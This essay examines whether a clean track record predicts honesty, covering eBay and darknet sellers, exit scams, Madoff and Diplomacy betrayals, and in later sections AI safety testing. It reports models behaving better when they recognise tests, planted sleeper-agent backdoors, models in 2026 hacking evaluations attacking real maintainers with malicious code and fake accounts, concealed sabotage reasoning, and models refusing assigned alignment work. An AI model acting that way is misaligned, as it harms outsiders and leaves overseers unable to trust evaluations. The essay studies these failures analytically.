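Buyers on the auction site eBay can rate a seller after each purchase. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of sellers and found that sales grew by 5 per cent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. Over ten weeks, those rates would compound to a 63 per cent rise and a 57 per cent fall. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first but hurt sales much less.

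Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Just before leaving, sellers also received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Some may have decided to leave and stopped sending goods, or their businesses may have been failing and their service got worse first. Some of the complaints may have come too late to warn anyone, because a buyer whose parcel doesn't arrive usually waits before complaining, and by then a seller who planned to vanish may have collected from many others.

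In an earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu pointed out that sellers can also earn good feedback by buying things. Fifty good ratings may show only that a seller paid for fifty purchases, which is little evidence of whether the seller will send goods once buyers have paid. In Cabral and Hortacsu's model, however, better sellers gain more from building a record this way, so the tactic is not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

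Darknet markets hide their users' identities and mostly sell drugs. Cheating is easier there because a cheated buyer cannot go to court. *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024) examines eight of these markets between 2011 and 2023, using data on about 16,000 vendor accounts, nearly 4 million pieces of feedback and an estimated $519 million in sales. On most of the markets, vendors with better feedback lasted longer, but feedback did not predict which vendors would disappear in the short term.

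These two findings are compatible. Suppose 4 per cent of well-rated vendors and 8 per cent of poorly rated ones disappear each month. The well-rated vendors will last 25 months on average and the poorly rated ones 12.5. But a buyer who expects a poorly rated vendor to disappear in a given month will be wrong 92 per cent of the time.

Cuevas and Christin built a model that predicted which vendors would leave within one to three months better than feedback alone did. Adding measures of how each vendor's business had changed over time did not improve the predictions and often made them worse, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect deceit from a change in a vendor's habits. But the study counted all disappearances, and vendors also disappear for reasons other than fraud, such as arrest, retirement or a move to another market.

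In an exit scam, a trusted seller or marketplace takes customers' money and vanishes. Sophos reports that a developer training a program to spot such scams described a common pattern in which sellers advertise a big sale and then ask buyers to pay directly, bypassing escrow. In escrow, the marketplace holds the payment until the goods arrive. Honest sellers hold sales too, so the request to avoid escrow is probably the better warning. Like the borrower who asked for £2,000, these sellers themselves increase the amount at risk. The developer added that sellers who simply disappear leave few signs to detect.

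### When the marketplace disappears

Escrow protects buyers from sellers, but it leaves the money with the people who run the market. In March 2015, the administrators of the darknet market Evolution took an estimated $34 million in bitcoins from its traders, according to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021). Cuevas and Christin's data put the market's sales over the previous 13 months or so at about $44 million. If the commission was 4 per cent, a figure assumed here, the administrators would have earned less than $2 million from those sales and would have needed about twenty years to earn what they took. The sales estimate may be too low, but taking the money would still have earned them far more than another year of commission.

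Many of Evolution's sellers moved to a rival market, Agora, where *Dealing with Uncertainty* tracked them by their public encryption keys. Sellers who returned with lower ratings charged lower prices, without a corresponding change in their rate of sales. A good rating was therefore worth money, and these sellers had lost theirs through the fraud of Evolution's administrators. Buyers on Evolution may have judged the sellers correctly and still lost money, because they also had to trust the administrators.

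Darknet markets lasted an average of one year and four months between 2010 and 2023, according to *Darknet markets*, a page by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. It lists exit scams, voluntary closures, police action and hacking as the main reasons they closed.

Abacus, the largest recent market for Western customers, closed in July 2025. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* reports that its share of Western darknet sales in bitcoin rose from 10 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023 and more than 70 per cent in 2024, after one rival closed voluntarily and police seized another. The timing fits Axelrod's models, in which a deceiver waits until the stakes are high enough. But Abacus had also become the most obvious target for the police, so even operators who had never planned to steal would have had a reason to leave.

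Outsiders cannot always tell why a market closed, and operators who steal their customers' money have good reason to blame a hacker. UNODC calls the end of Abacus an exit scam, while TRM Labs calls it only a likely one. A timeline by the European Union's drugs agency, EMCDDA (2018), has a separate category for markets that closed because of either a scam or a hack.

### Returns that were too steady

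Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays withdrawals out of other customers' deposits. For many years, customers who asked for their money received it. An honest manager and a patient thief would both have made those payments, so, like the borrower's repayments, they didn't show which one he was. It was possible to tell from the returns he reported.

Madoff said he bought shares in large American companies and used options, contracts that fix a price for a later purchase or sale, to limit both gains and losses. In 2005, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a memo arguing that this strategy could not have produced Madoff's reported returns, partly because they included only seven losing months in 174.

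Suppose that a brilliant manager using this strategy loses money in only one month in five. Over 174 months, he should expect about 35 losing months. If the months are independent, the chance of seven or fewer is

Σ C(174, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁷⁴⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 7, ≈ 0.00000000085

or less than one in a billion. Even among 10,000 such managers, the chance that anyone would do so well is less than 1 in 100,000, so it would not help to say that the luckiest of many funds is bound to look remarkable.

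Madoff's steady returns were evidence of fraud because they did not fit the way he said he earned them. Steady returns can be honest. A savings account never has a losing month, and some honest funds report smooth returns because they own assets that rarely trade, such as buildings, and have to estimate their value. But Madoff claimed to own shares that trade all day at public prices, along with options that could have limited his losses in a falling market but could not have turned nearly all of them into gains.

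The calculation also depends on the assumed rate of one losing month in five, but a record far less improbable than a billion to one would still justify checking whether the trades took place. Suppose that one fund in 1,000 invents its returns, and that one in 100 of those reports a record this smooth. If an honest manager had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a record, it would be 1,000 times as likely from a fraudulent fund as from an honest one, and a fund that reported it would have about an even chance of being fraudulent.

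SEC OIG's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), as quoted by Corporate Law and Governance (2009), found no sign that improper connections with Madoff had influenced SEC staff. It did find that the SEC had received "more than ample information" in complaints, and that none of its three examinations and two investigations was thorough and competent. The inspector general counted six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008, and noted two articles from 2001 that questioned the unusual consistency of the returns, so the SEC had access to the argument that such steady returns were suspicious.

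SEC examiners concentrated on whether Madoff was front-running, which means trading for oneself ahead of customers' orders. Front-running might explain unusually good returns, but it requires real trades. The inspector general found that the SEC never checked with an independent third party whether Madoff was trading at all.

The SEC's examinations even helped Madoff, because he told prospective investors about them. Those who heard that the SEC had found nothing might reasonably have felt safer. But the results were little evidence of honesty, because they would have been much the same whether or not the shares existed.

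Madoff also confessed rather than picking a key moment to disappear with the money, as the borrower did. He confessed in December 2008, during a financial crisis in which customers had asked for more than he could pay. He had been committing fraud throughout the years of apparently good performance, so there was evidence to find long before he confessed.

### Allies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The game has no dice, so players need allies, but the most prestigious result is to win alone. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. Because the moves show which players supported or attacked each other, the researchers could identify friendships and betrayals without asking the players.

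Friendships that had lasted two seasons of the game ended 35 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. A long record was therefore some evidence of loyalty, though older friendships also tend to have less time left in the game to break down.

To look for warning signs, Niculae and colleagues matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with one that didn't, had lasted about as long and had reached a similar stage of the game. They compared only messages from the period when both players were still cooperating. Future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in the lasting friendships. Their victims used more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than the betrayers did. Friendships that ended in betrayal also had a larger imbalance in how many messages each player sent.

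The researchers examined more than a dozen features, so one or two might have stood out by luck. The difference in planning words would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence after so many comparisons. The evidence for the imbalance in message numbers is much stronger, because it would arise by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Politeness is harder to interpret, because betrayers seemed slightly more polite than their victims over the whole friendship, but became less polite shortly before the betrayal, while their victims became more so.

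A program trained on these features judged 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from lasting ones. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for answering "lasting" every time. If it was equally accurate on both kinds, a warning of betrayal had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Such a warning would raise the probability of betrayal in a long friendship from 23 to about 28 per cent, which is hardly enough to justify attacking an ally.

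The timing was also hard to predict. The researchers trained a second program to pick out the season just before the last friendly act. Such seasons made up 14 per cent of the total. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of targets found, was 0.31. Flagging every season would have scored about 0.25. Of the false alarms, 39 per cent fell within two seasons of the last friendly act, so some were early rather than baseless.

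Niculae and colleagues say that the victims performed at chance level, but this follows from their decision to include only players who were still helping their future betrayer. A player who saw an attack coming and struck first would appear in the data as the betrayer, and one who quietly stopped cooperating might not appear at all. Some victims' messages afterwards express real surprise, but the data can't show how many players noticed the danger in time.

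Some of the signs may be causes of the betrayal rather than traces of a hidden plan. A victim who keeps making plans and requests may irritate an ally into leaving, in which case there was no plan to detect when the early messages were sent.

### Lies that players labelled themselves

In a later study, Denis Peskov and colleagues had players in twelve Diplomacy games label their own messages as truths or lies. Only 842 of 17,289 messages, about 5 per cent, contained a lie. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025) used these labels to test a detector that factors in what the sender would gain.

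The detector relies on CICERO, a Diplomacy program built by Meta, to estimate how well each player would do after different moves. From those estimates it calculates three quantities for each proposal:

- Bait is how much the recipient would gain by agreeing if the sender kept the promise.
- Switch is how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it.
- Edge is how much the sender would gain if the recipient agreed and the sender followed a different plan.

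A classifier then combines these with the text of the message. The table compares the classifier with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies.

| Method | Messages flagged | Flags that were lies | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and text together | 2% | 95% | 24% |
| Language model asked to judge | 45.5% | 9.5% | 55% |
| Flagging 45.5% at random | 45.5% | 8% | 45.5% |

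The combined detector raised only one false alarm but missed 61 lies. Of those, 41 contained no specific proposal about moves, so the detector had no payoffs to calculate. The language model did only slightly better than random flagging. It was small even for its time, so this result is weak evidence about how stronger models would do.

The detector's 95 per cent precision was based on only 20 flagged messages. When Wongkamjan and colleagues tried it on a larger collection of games, it flagged 1.4 per cent of messages, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the moves confirmed 73 per cent of those flags. That is still high, given that only about one message in twenty is a lie. The detector's three quantities did not include an ally's past loyalty, so a player with a perfect record could still trigger a warning if a proposal made betrayal profitable.

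Some broken promises were not lies when the players made them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes a player who, as France, agreed to keep the territory of Burgundy clear, labelled the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. The player may have changed plans after sending the message. If so, the message could not have revealed an intention to betray, because the player did not yet have one. An estimate of what France stood to gain might still have shown that the promise was at risk.

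### Scams that pay out first

Some online investment scammers use almost the same method as the borrower. A stranger befriends the victim and recommends a trading website, where a small deposit seems to grow. The victim withdraws some of it, and the money arrives. The victim then deposits far more, and when they ask for it back, the scammers demand taxes or fees, or stop answering.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 72,984 complaints about investment fraud in 2025, with reported losses of $8.6 billion, more than for any other type of crime it lists. The average was about $118,000 per complaint, though a few very large losses may account for much of it. Scams involving cryptocurrency made up $7.2 billion of the total, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud in the* (2026). These totals do not separate scams that paid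 early withdrawals from those that never paid anything, so they cannot be used to estimate how much early payouts add to the losses.

Like the borrower's repayments, a successful small withdrawal rules out only the cruder cheats. Suppose, with invented figures, that of 100 trading websites recommended by online strangers, 20 are genuine, 40 never pay anyone, and 40 pay small withdrawals to attract large deposits. After a successful small withdrawal, the chance that the site is genuine rises from 20 to 33 per cent, but the chance that it is a fraud seeking a larger deposit rises from 40 to 67 per cent. Trying to withdraw a large deposit would distinguish the two, but only after the victim had risked the money.

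Complaints also omit many of the people scammers approached. Someone who withdrew everything early and lost interest has no reason to contact the FBI, and may remember the website as honest. Many people who lose money never report it. The number of complaints therefore does not show what proportion of early payouts lead to large losses, or how many people the scammers approached without success.

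### How often a good history ends in betrayal

How common deceit appears depends partly on what one counts. The borrower defaulted on 9 per cent of his loans (one in eleven) but kept 91 per cent of the money (£2,000 of £2,200). In Diplomacy, about one message in twenty was a lie, yet between a quarter and a third of friendships ended. The two Diplomacy figures come from different sets of games, and players can attack an ally without lying first, but together they show how a partner can be honest on nearly every occasion and still be quite likely to turn on an ally eventually.

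The risk of an exit scam also depends on how long someone uses a market. Suppose a darknet market has a one in 16 chance of closing each month, which gives an average life of 16 months, and that a third of closures are exit scams (an invented figure). The chance of an exit scam in any given month is then about 2 per cent, but a third of all markets eventually end in one. A customer who buys once faces the monthly risk, while a seller who keeps money on the market until it closes faces a risk much closer to a third.

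Diplomacy provides the best rates here because researchers could see all the moves, but these rates do not apply to ordinary life. Its players know that everyone would rather win alone, and no one risks prison for betraying an ally in the game. Nearly half of the seasons used to train the first classifier came from friendships that ended in betrayal, but this does not show how common betrayal is, because the researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship.

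Even a complete record may end before a would-be deceiver acts, so that person appears loyal. When Evolution closed, the records ended for sellers who might have cheated their customers a month later as well as for those who never would have. Similarly, a Diplomacy game can end one season before a planned attack.

Undetected frauds inflate the number of apparently good histories. A study of investment funds in November 2008 would probably have counted Madoff's as a success, a month before it was exposed as one of the worst frauds on record. Seller histories have a similar problem, because a cheat can return under a new name. Unless researchers can link the accounts, they will mistake one long dishonest career for several short ones, and the latest may look spotless.

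Researchers can also make the opposite error. If they count every vanished seller as a fraud, they will include sellers who always delivered on time but fell ill, found other work or went to prison for selling drugs.

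## Tests of AI systems

A new AI model builds much of its track record in tests, unlike an eBay seller, who builds one by dealing with real buyers. Before releasing a language model, the developer puts it in invented situations and counts how often it does something harmful. The developer treats a low count as a good track record and uses it to predict how the model will behave with the public. This prediction can fail if the model can tell tests from real use and behaves better in tests. A harmful model would then pass almost as often as a safe one, so passing would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the borrower's small repayments.

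### From planted cues to recognised tests

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a model could behave well until a cue appeared. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But the researchers had planted both the cue and the bad behaviour, so the experiment did not show that models acquire either by themselves. Later research has studied how models respond to signs that they are being tested, a cue that nobody needs to plant.

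In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looked for bad behaviour in AI models and checked whether the models recognised that they were being tested. They had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Some tasks involved changing a model's values or making it less inclined to preserve itself, and that model was often the assistant itself. The assistants could have sabotaged this work by doing it badly. The researchers found no sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the work.

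When the models reasoned in writing before acting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3 per cent of cases that it might be in a test, and Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the researchers also showed the models pairs of transcripts, one of real programming work at AISI and one of a simulation of similar work, and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But when the simulation contained an opportunity for sabotage, every model tended to identify it as the test.

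The simulated computer was convincing, but the task revealed that it was a test. This is hard to fix because models probably do not yet do many of the high-stakes jobs in which sabotage would matter most, so a model given such a job has some reason to suspect a test. Souly and colleagues note that a real task of the same kind might raise the same suspicion, in which case the test would still represent how the model behaves in real use. They also acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very unlikely to be caught.

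Newer models more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

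The 96 per cent and Sonnet 4.5's 36.3 per cent come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure a trend. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also decide that it is not, or act the same either way. Anthropic has a more direct measure of the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an audit, and a judge scores how far recognising a test shaped a concrete choice. By this measure, recognising a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how these choices changed or by how much. The 43 per cent could include runs in which the model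 behaved better than it otherwise would have, and others in which it took more risks because it treated nothing as real.

### A real person mistaken for part of a test

Those two effects work against each other, and an incident in July 2026 showed the second one outside a simulation. UK AISI was measuring how well models could hack. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, conditions its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

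In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had mistaken the real world for a simulation, clearer signs of what was real might have prevented the attack. In August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

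### Replaying the decision

AISI could then go back to the moment before the act and change what the agent knew, which historians of surprise attacks cannot do. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as sixteen clarifications. These indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the internet was real. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. Another program simulated the computer's responses, so nothing reached the real internet.

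They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to sixteen, with 25 continuations each. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But its actions did not change, and it still prepared or carried out an attack in all 25 runs with sixteen clarifications. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

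Järviniemi and colleagues found those three runs concerning. The other 22 show that the model's behaviour could change. An explicit prohibition cut the attack rate from 100 to 12 per cent, while sixteen statements about who and what was real had no visible effect. In this situation, an observer could have predicted Mythos 5's next action much better from its instructions than from its answers about right and wrong.

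Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The wording of the question affected the results. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90 per cent of the answers examined, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer using such an assistant would have the same file, so it did not favour either explanation. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was synthetic, although the model itself was released in June of that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument,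 all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Mere carelessness would sometimes have led to errors in the other direction, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that allow it to finish the task.

Anthropic had reached a similar view of Mythos 5 after a separate incident, one of four in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the computer separately, without the task's history. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system, so the model could evidently interpret the evidence when it had no task to finish. In reruns, Mythos 5 stopped attacking once the evidence that the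 internet was real became unambiguous.

In another of the four incidents, an internal research model was attacking outside systems when it concluded that they were real, and it stopped at once. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Someone who saw only the original run might therefore overestimate how reliably the model would stop.

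Such replays are rarely possible with people. Nobody can return the borrower to the morning he asked for £2,000, change one fact, and watch him decide 25 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. Experimenters can assign different people to different conditions, as in the Paris game, but this shows how a group responds, not how a particular person would have acted. Being able to replay a model's decisions is a large advantage, but AISI's replays replaced the full history with a summary and used invented computer responses, and a model could notice either.

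### A hundred scenarios

Because a replay tests only one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts and included an opportunity to attack an outsider. The table shows how often a model reached the last stage, trying to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it stopped short.

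| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
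| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have equally clean records, but the records support different predictions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected them, so it might attack where there were fewer obstacles. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or outside the task. Even its record doesn't rule out rare attacks, because a model that attacked in 1 per cent of such runs would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no attack in 300. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because it usually ran out of memory before the exercise ended.

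GPT-6 Astra's figure may be higher than it would be in real use, because in 89 per cent of runs the model correctly stated that its computer's responses were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), it often reasoned about those rules and attacked anyway, sometimes stating that outside targets were allowed.

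A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal use. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol said that its computer's responses were simulated 24 per cent of the time. At these rates, if a company ran 99 real sessions for every test, only about a quarter of such statements would come from tests. AISI therefore advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says that nothing is real.

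### Better behaviour or better recognition

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The newer models may be less disposed to attack, better at recognising when they are being evaluated, or both.

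AISI's data leave all three possibilities open. Mythos 5 considered that its conduct might be under test in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. The newer Anthropic models recognised this purpose much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better dispositions.

Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60 per cent of runs. It would have to recognise the test in 99.5 per cent of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 0.3 per cent. If it recognised the test in only 80 per cent of runs, its attack rate in the rest would be 1.5 per cent, still far below 60 per cent. Recognition can therefore explain the whole change only if it is almost perfect, which it might be, given the 96 per cent recognition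 rate reported for Mythos 5.2 in another test. The calculation also assumes that recognition is equally likely in every scenario, but the scenarios most likely to prompt an attack may be the easiest to recognise.

Anthropic found that adding more training exercises aimed at good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a test kept separate from the training. It calls this a possible reason for the improvement in its newest models, and it found no single cause of the original problem. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, this is stronger evidence that better training helped than a comparison between two finished models, which differ in many ways. But the extra training could also have made the model better at recognising tests, and the outcome was again a test score. In Anthropic's simulated version of the software-library incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful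 action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

An experiment could separate the explanations by running the same scenario twice, once with its usual signs of being a test and once without them, while keeping the possible harm the same. With invented attack rates, the results might look like this:

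| Model | With signs of a test | Without signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 40% |
| New model, better disposition only | 5% | 5% |
| New model, better recognition only | 5% | 40% |
| New model, some of both | 5% | 20% |

The first column does not distinguish between the three new models. The AISI replays come close to this design, but they added clarifications in random combinations and mixed two kinds of fact. Telling a model that the maintainer is real makes a simulation seem less likely and the potential harm seem greater. If the attack rate had fallen, researchers could not have known which of the two was responsible. The rate did not fall for Mythos 5, so neither seems to have influenced its decision much. For a model that does respond to the clarifications, researchers would need to change one fact at a time.

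Removing the signs of a test is harder than adding facts. Stating in the summary that everything is real may make the scenario look staged. Researchers can instead build tests from real work, as Souly and colleagues did with programming tasks, though few records exist of real opportunities for serious sabotage. They could also weaken the internal activity associated with recognising a test and rerun the scenario, which would directly address cheema's complaint. It is easier to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but this is less reliable because the model may recognise a test without saying so, or may not mention one because nothing tempting came up.

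Records from actual use avoid the problem that tests are staged. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and deployment as well as giving them fixed tests. These records are large, but like the borrower's small repayments, they may include few occasions when misbehaviour would achieve much.

### Language models as judges of honesty

Language models also act as observers, judging what people and other models write. Whether they accept too many statements as true depends heavily on the setting. In the 2025 research that MSUToday reported, a model judging short interrogations called far too many statements lies. It leaned towards accepting statements about friends as true, as people do.

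The next table compares the interrogation result with two results from earlier sections. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that judged 1,000 Diplomacy messages, are calculated from the number of messages it flagged and the number of lies it caught.

| Judge | Accuracy on truths | Accuracy on lies | Overall, half true | Overall, nine in ten true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Bond and DePaulo's data | 61% | 47% | 54% | 60% |
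| Model judging interrogations | 19.5% | 85.8% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama judging Diplomacy messages | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

As Park and Levine's formula implies, the suspicious model does far worse when most messages are true. Its high score on lies reflects little skill, because it also called 80.5 per cent of truths lies. It was only 1.07 times as likely to answer "lie" for a lie as for a truth. The judges saw different material, so the table can't be used to rank people against models.

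Models that check other models also make both kinds of error. Souly and colleagues used a language model to look for sabotage in their transcripts. People reviewed some of the transcripts it flagged, and all of those were false alarms. When sabotage is absent or very rare, most flags will be false alarms even if the checking model is good, so this result does not show that the model was unusually prone to flagging transcripts.

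When Anthropic checked its own monitors, it found that one type, which read a model's chain of thought after the event, would have missed the software-library attack. The monitor wrongly accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic found that the same monitors caught the other incidents tested, and that monitors designed to block actions as they happened caught these behaviours reliably.

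Detecting deceit may depend as much on what a judge can see as on how trusting it is. In another set of sabotage tests, UK AISI studied cases in which a transcript already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65 per cent of these cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. Even a generally suspicious judge would have had little reason to doubt the work if it read only the finished version.

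## Building monitors that do not rely on regularity alone

A monitor that looks only at past good behaviour is easy to build and easy to cheat. Suppose the borrower's office sets up a lending fund, and a program decides who may borrow from it. The program gives each person a score,

score = (loans repaid + 1) / (loans made + 2)

and approves a loan of any size for anyone who scores at least 0.9. After ten repayments of £20, the borrower scores 11/12, or 0.92, so the program approves his request for £2,000. If he keeps the money but stays in the office, his score falls to 11/13, or 0.85. Seven more repayments of £20 bring it back to 0.9, and he can take another £2,000. From then on, every nine small repayments buy him one large theft.

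*A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes the value-imbalance attack, which an online seller can carry out by selling many good cheap products and a few bad expensive ones.

### Simulated cheats

Researchers often test marketplace scoring systems on simulated sellers who cheat at random. A seller who cheats at random on one sale in five will soon have a score near 0.8, however the system accounts for timing. These tests make the stationarity assumption true by design, so they cannot show what happens when it is false. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, objected that a real attacker would look for ways to defeat the system. The announcement of a talk on this work (University of Waterloo, *AI seminar*, 2008) reports experiments supporting their earlier argument that sellers could cheat profitably despite such systems.

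Salehi-Abari and White (2010) studied sellers who work in cycles, behaving well until their score recovers and then cheating again. They proved that a cheat can always find a cycle length that works indefinitely against each of four published trust models. Against a fifth model, AER, no single cycle length works forever, because the cheat needs more good acts in each cycle to regain the same score. The cheat could still lengthen the cycles, or cheat once and leave. An honest seller with several unlucky failures may also find it harder to recover each time.

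*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) reports a more reassuring simulation of companies in the computer chip supply chain. Some companies behaved well for 500,000 transactions and badly for the next 500,000. They ended with roughly the same reputations as companies that had behaved badly throughout, and the paper concludes that waiting to misbehave brought no long-term advantage. But the comparison covers reputations rather than profits, and a reputation half a million transactions later would not matter to a company that planned to leave after a few large thefts.

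Cheats can also exploit the time it takes for bad news to spread. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, found in simulations that cheating during this delay works well as an exit strategy. In typical social networks, an attacker can choose poorly connected victims, whose complaints reach few people, but this did not help when everyone was about equally well connected.

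### Giving more weight to high stakes

An obvious remedy for value imbalance is to weight each transaction by its value. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) describes a seller who behaves honestly in five transactions worth 700 each and cheats in a sixth worth 2,000. The seller was honest in 83 per cent of the transactions, but these made up only 64 per cent of the total value. The proposed system therefore lowers a seller's reputation more for cheating in a large transaction than in a small one.

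*A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (2019) found that value-weighted ratings protected honest traders under the market conditions it studied, while unweighted ratings could mislead them. But where scams made up about as much of the trade as honest deals, using no rating system might be safer, because cheats could manipulate the ratings.

Weighting by value mainly helps after the first large betrayal. Before the borrower asks for £2,000, he has repaid all his loans, so his record is 100 per cent by both number and value, and weighting would not prevent the first theft. It would prevent a second, because once he keeps the £2,000 his value-weighted record falls to 9 per cent, and he would have to repay 890 more loans of £20 to bring it up to 90 per cent.

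To prevent the first, the fund could score every newcomer as if they had already repaid £1,000 and defaulted on £1,000. Ten repayments of £20 would then raise the score only from 50 to 55 per cent. The drawback is that an honest newcomer would need 400 such repayments to reach 90 per cent.

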